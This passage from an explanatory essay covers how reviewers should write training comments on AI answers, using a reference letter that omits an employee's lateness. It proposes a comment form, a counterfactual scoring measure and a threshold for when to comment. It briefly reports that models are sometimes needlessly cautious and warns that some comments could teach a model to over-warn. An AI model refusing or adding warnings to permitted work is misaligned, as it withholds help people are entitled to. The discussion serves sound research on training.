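This comment gives a reason the letter was right. A model could apply that reason to a reference for someone with a different fault, or to a used car advertisement, where it may leave out a scratch under the bumper but shouldn't write "immaculate". But the reason could be wrong or too broad. The second sentence alone might lead a model to leave out faulty brakes too, as long as it never praised them. The cheese experiment showed that models can generalize from a bad reason as readily as from a good one.

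> This is fine for a job with flexible hours. If Deeks would have to open the office at seven every morning, leaving out his lateness would mislead the employer, and the model should raise it with the manager first.

This reviewer names a fact that would make the same letter wrong. Unlike the previous comment, this one shows the model when it should no longer leave out a fault. But many such comments could teach a model to mention lateness to every manager.

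> Good as it stands. Leave it unchanged.

Unlike the first comment, this one tells the model what to do. It could teach a model that reviews its own drafts to stop when a draft is good enough. Cen and colleagues trained their model to write nearly the same comment about accurate captions, saying that they needed no edits and should "remain exactly the same". But if 98% of the answers pass, a model could learn to write this every time and usually be right, so the training data would also need enough flawed answers with real corrections. The comment also rules out small improvements, such as adding a question to the manager about the new job's hours.

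#### Using the changed fact

The fifth comment is probably the most useful of the six, but a developer should turn it into new training examples. Researchers already test models with such changes. In one case from *DailySafe* (2026), a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters. The user's vehicle is 2.26 meters high in one version of the conversation and 2.00 meters in the other, and everything else the user says stays the same. *DailySafe* tested four current models on both versions of 60 such cases. When a model stepped in to prevent the risk in the unsafe version, it went ahead in the safe one between 70% and 83% of the time. So current models usually notice the fact that matters, though they are still sometimes cautious for no reason.

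A reviewer has to choose the change carefully. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) generates updates that make a different answer correct, and requires each one to be realistic, support exactly one new answer and come with a short explanation. These are good requirements for a reviewer's changes too. A model would learn nothing useful from a comment that the letter would be wrong if the new employer were a front for a spy agency, because almost any letter would be wrong in that case.

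Changing one fact may not be enough. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) combines two changes in a group of four examples. A photo of a damaged lifting sling calls for a warning if the user wants to lift something with it, but not if the user is planning a lesson without a load. The Deeks case has the same structure:

| | New job has a fixed early start | New job has flexible hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deeks was often late | Raise it with the manager | Write the letter |
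| Deeks was always on time | Write the letter | Write the letter |

Let f be 1 if the model raises punctuality with the manager and 0 if it just writes the letter. The measure, adapted from the paper, is

Δ = (f_late,fixed − f_late,flexible) − (f_on time,fixed − f_on time,flexible).

A model that behaves as in the table scores (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A model that brings up lateness regardless of the hours scores (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0. One that brings up punctuality whenever the hours are fixed scores (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. If the developer changed only whether Deeks was late and kept the early start, the second model would look perfect. All four examples together show that it ignores the hours.

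### A short form for comments

The useful parts of these comments fit into six short entries. The table gives an example of each for the Deeks letter and shows whether the entry rests on experiments or inference. Nobody appears to have tested all six entries together.

| Part | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass | Experiment, in part: training on verdicts and critiques together improved video captions |
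| Passage | From "His work was accurate" to "patient with both" | Experiment, in part: marked passages helped, but mostly on flawed answers |
| Principle | A reference may leave out a fault if it doesn't suggest the opposite and the reader is unlikely to need to know | Experiment, in part: explanations helped in training documents and rewritten answers, not in comments like this |
| What would change the verdict | The new job has a fixed early start | Inference |
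| Revise? | No | Inference |
| Confidence | 85% | Inference |

A comment should probably give its verdict before its critique. Cen and colleagues' captioning model picked the better caption about 91% of the time when it gave its verdict first, and about 80% when it wrote a critique first. However, the model had been trained to give verdicts directly, so one trained differently might do better with the critique first.

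The principle has to be more general than the passage, or it will apply only to accounts assistants. It also has to be specific enough that it could be wrong, unlike "Be honest and helpful", which would fit every acceptable answer.

"Revise?" needs its own entry because a reviewer can see a possible improvement and still think the answer should stay as it is. In Tianzhu Zhang's tests, self-revision did the least damage when models were told to keep their answers by default. This is related evidence, but it concerns instructions given to a model during a task, not comments used in training.

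Reviewers state their confidence so that the developer can drop doubtful comments or give them less weight. The reviewer of the Deeks letter is only 85% sure because the manager never mentioned the new job's hours, and another reviewer might reasonably answer "yes" to revision and suggest asking about them. Developers could check these figures by having a second reviewer look at a sample. If second reviewers agree with only 60% of the comments marked 85%, the first reviewers are overconfident.

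Reviewers should be able to leave any entry after the verdict blank. A form that requires a principle and a changed fact for every answer would lead tired reviewers to make them up. Similarly, code reviewers rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked them for a fix.

### When to write nothing

A comment on a passing answer has to clear a higher bar than a correction, because there is less to gain. Suppose a comment is right with probability p. It brings a gain g if it is right, does harm h if it is wrong, and costs c to write. It is worth writing if

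p > (h + c) / (g + h).

If g is 10, h is 1 and c is 0.5 for a badly flawed answer, the comment is worth writing when the reviewer is at least 14% sure of it. If g is only 1 for an answer that already passes, and h and c stay the same, the reviewer has to be at least 75% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why commenting on everything, which works well on poor answers, can be a bad habit with good ones.

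Leaving no comment is usually best when the only suggestion is a matter of taste, when the reviewer doesn't know the facts the answer depends on, or when the comment would repeat a point that already appears hundreds of times in the training data.

#### Choosing which answers to comment on

Reviewers can't read everything, so a developer might try to pick out the answers most worth a comment. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing answers when they used an expert's comments to improve a reward model's prompt: picking at random, picking those on which the reward model's scores varied most, and picking those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither of the last two methods brought the reward model's judgments closer to the expert's than random selection did. Two prompts written from the same comments differed more than the selection methods did on average.

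This result is discouraging for clever selection, but it is narrow. The researchers chose from pools of only about 100 answers and put only a handful of comments in each prompt. They didn't test selection for fine-tuning, or for comments that train the writing model directly. Their methods also prioritized answers that were hard to score, which are not necessarily the most informative.

A random sample is therefore a sensible place to start. It is easy to draw, and it shows reviewers what the model ordinarily does, including the phrases it repeats. The developer could then add answers that seem likely to draw useful comments. These include good answers to difficult requests that the model usually fails at, since students learned most from feedback on correct answers they had doubted. They also include answers that would be harmful if the request changed in a small, realistic way. The Deeks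 letter is one of these, because many accounts jobs start at a fixed time.

To find out whether the added answers are worth reviewing, the developer can spend the same number of hours reviewing a purely random sample, train a second copy of the model on the resulting comments, and compare the two copies on new requests.
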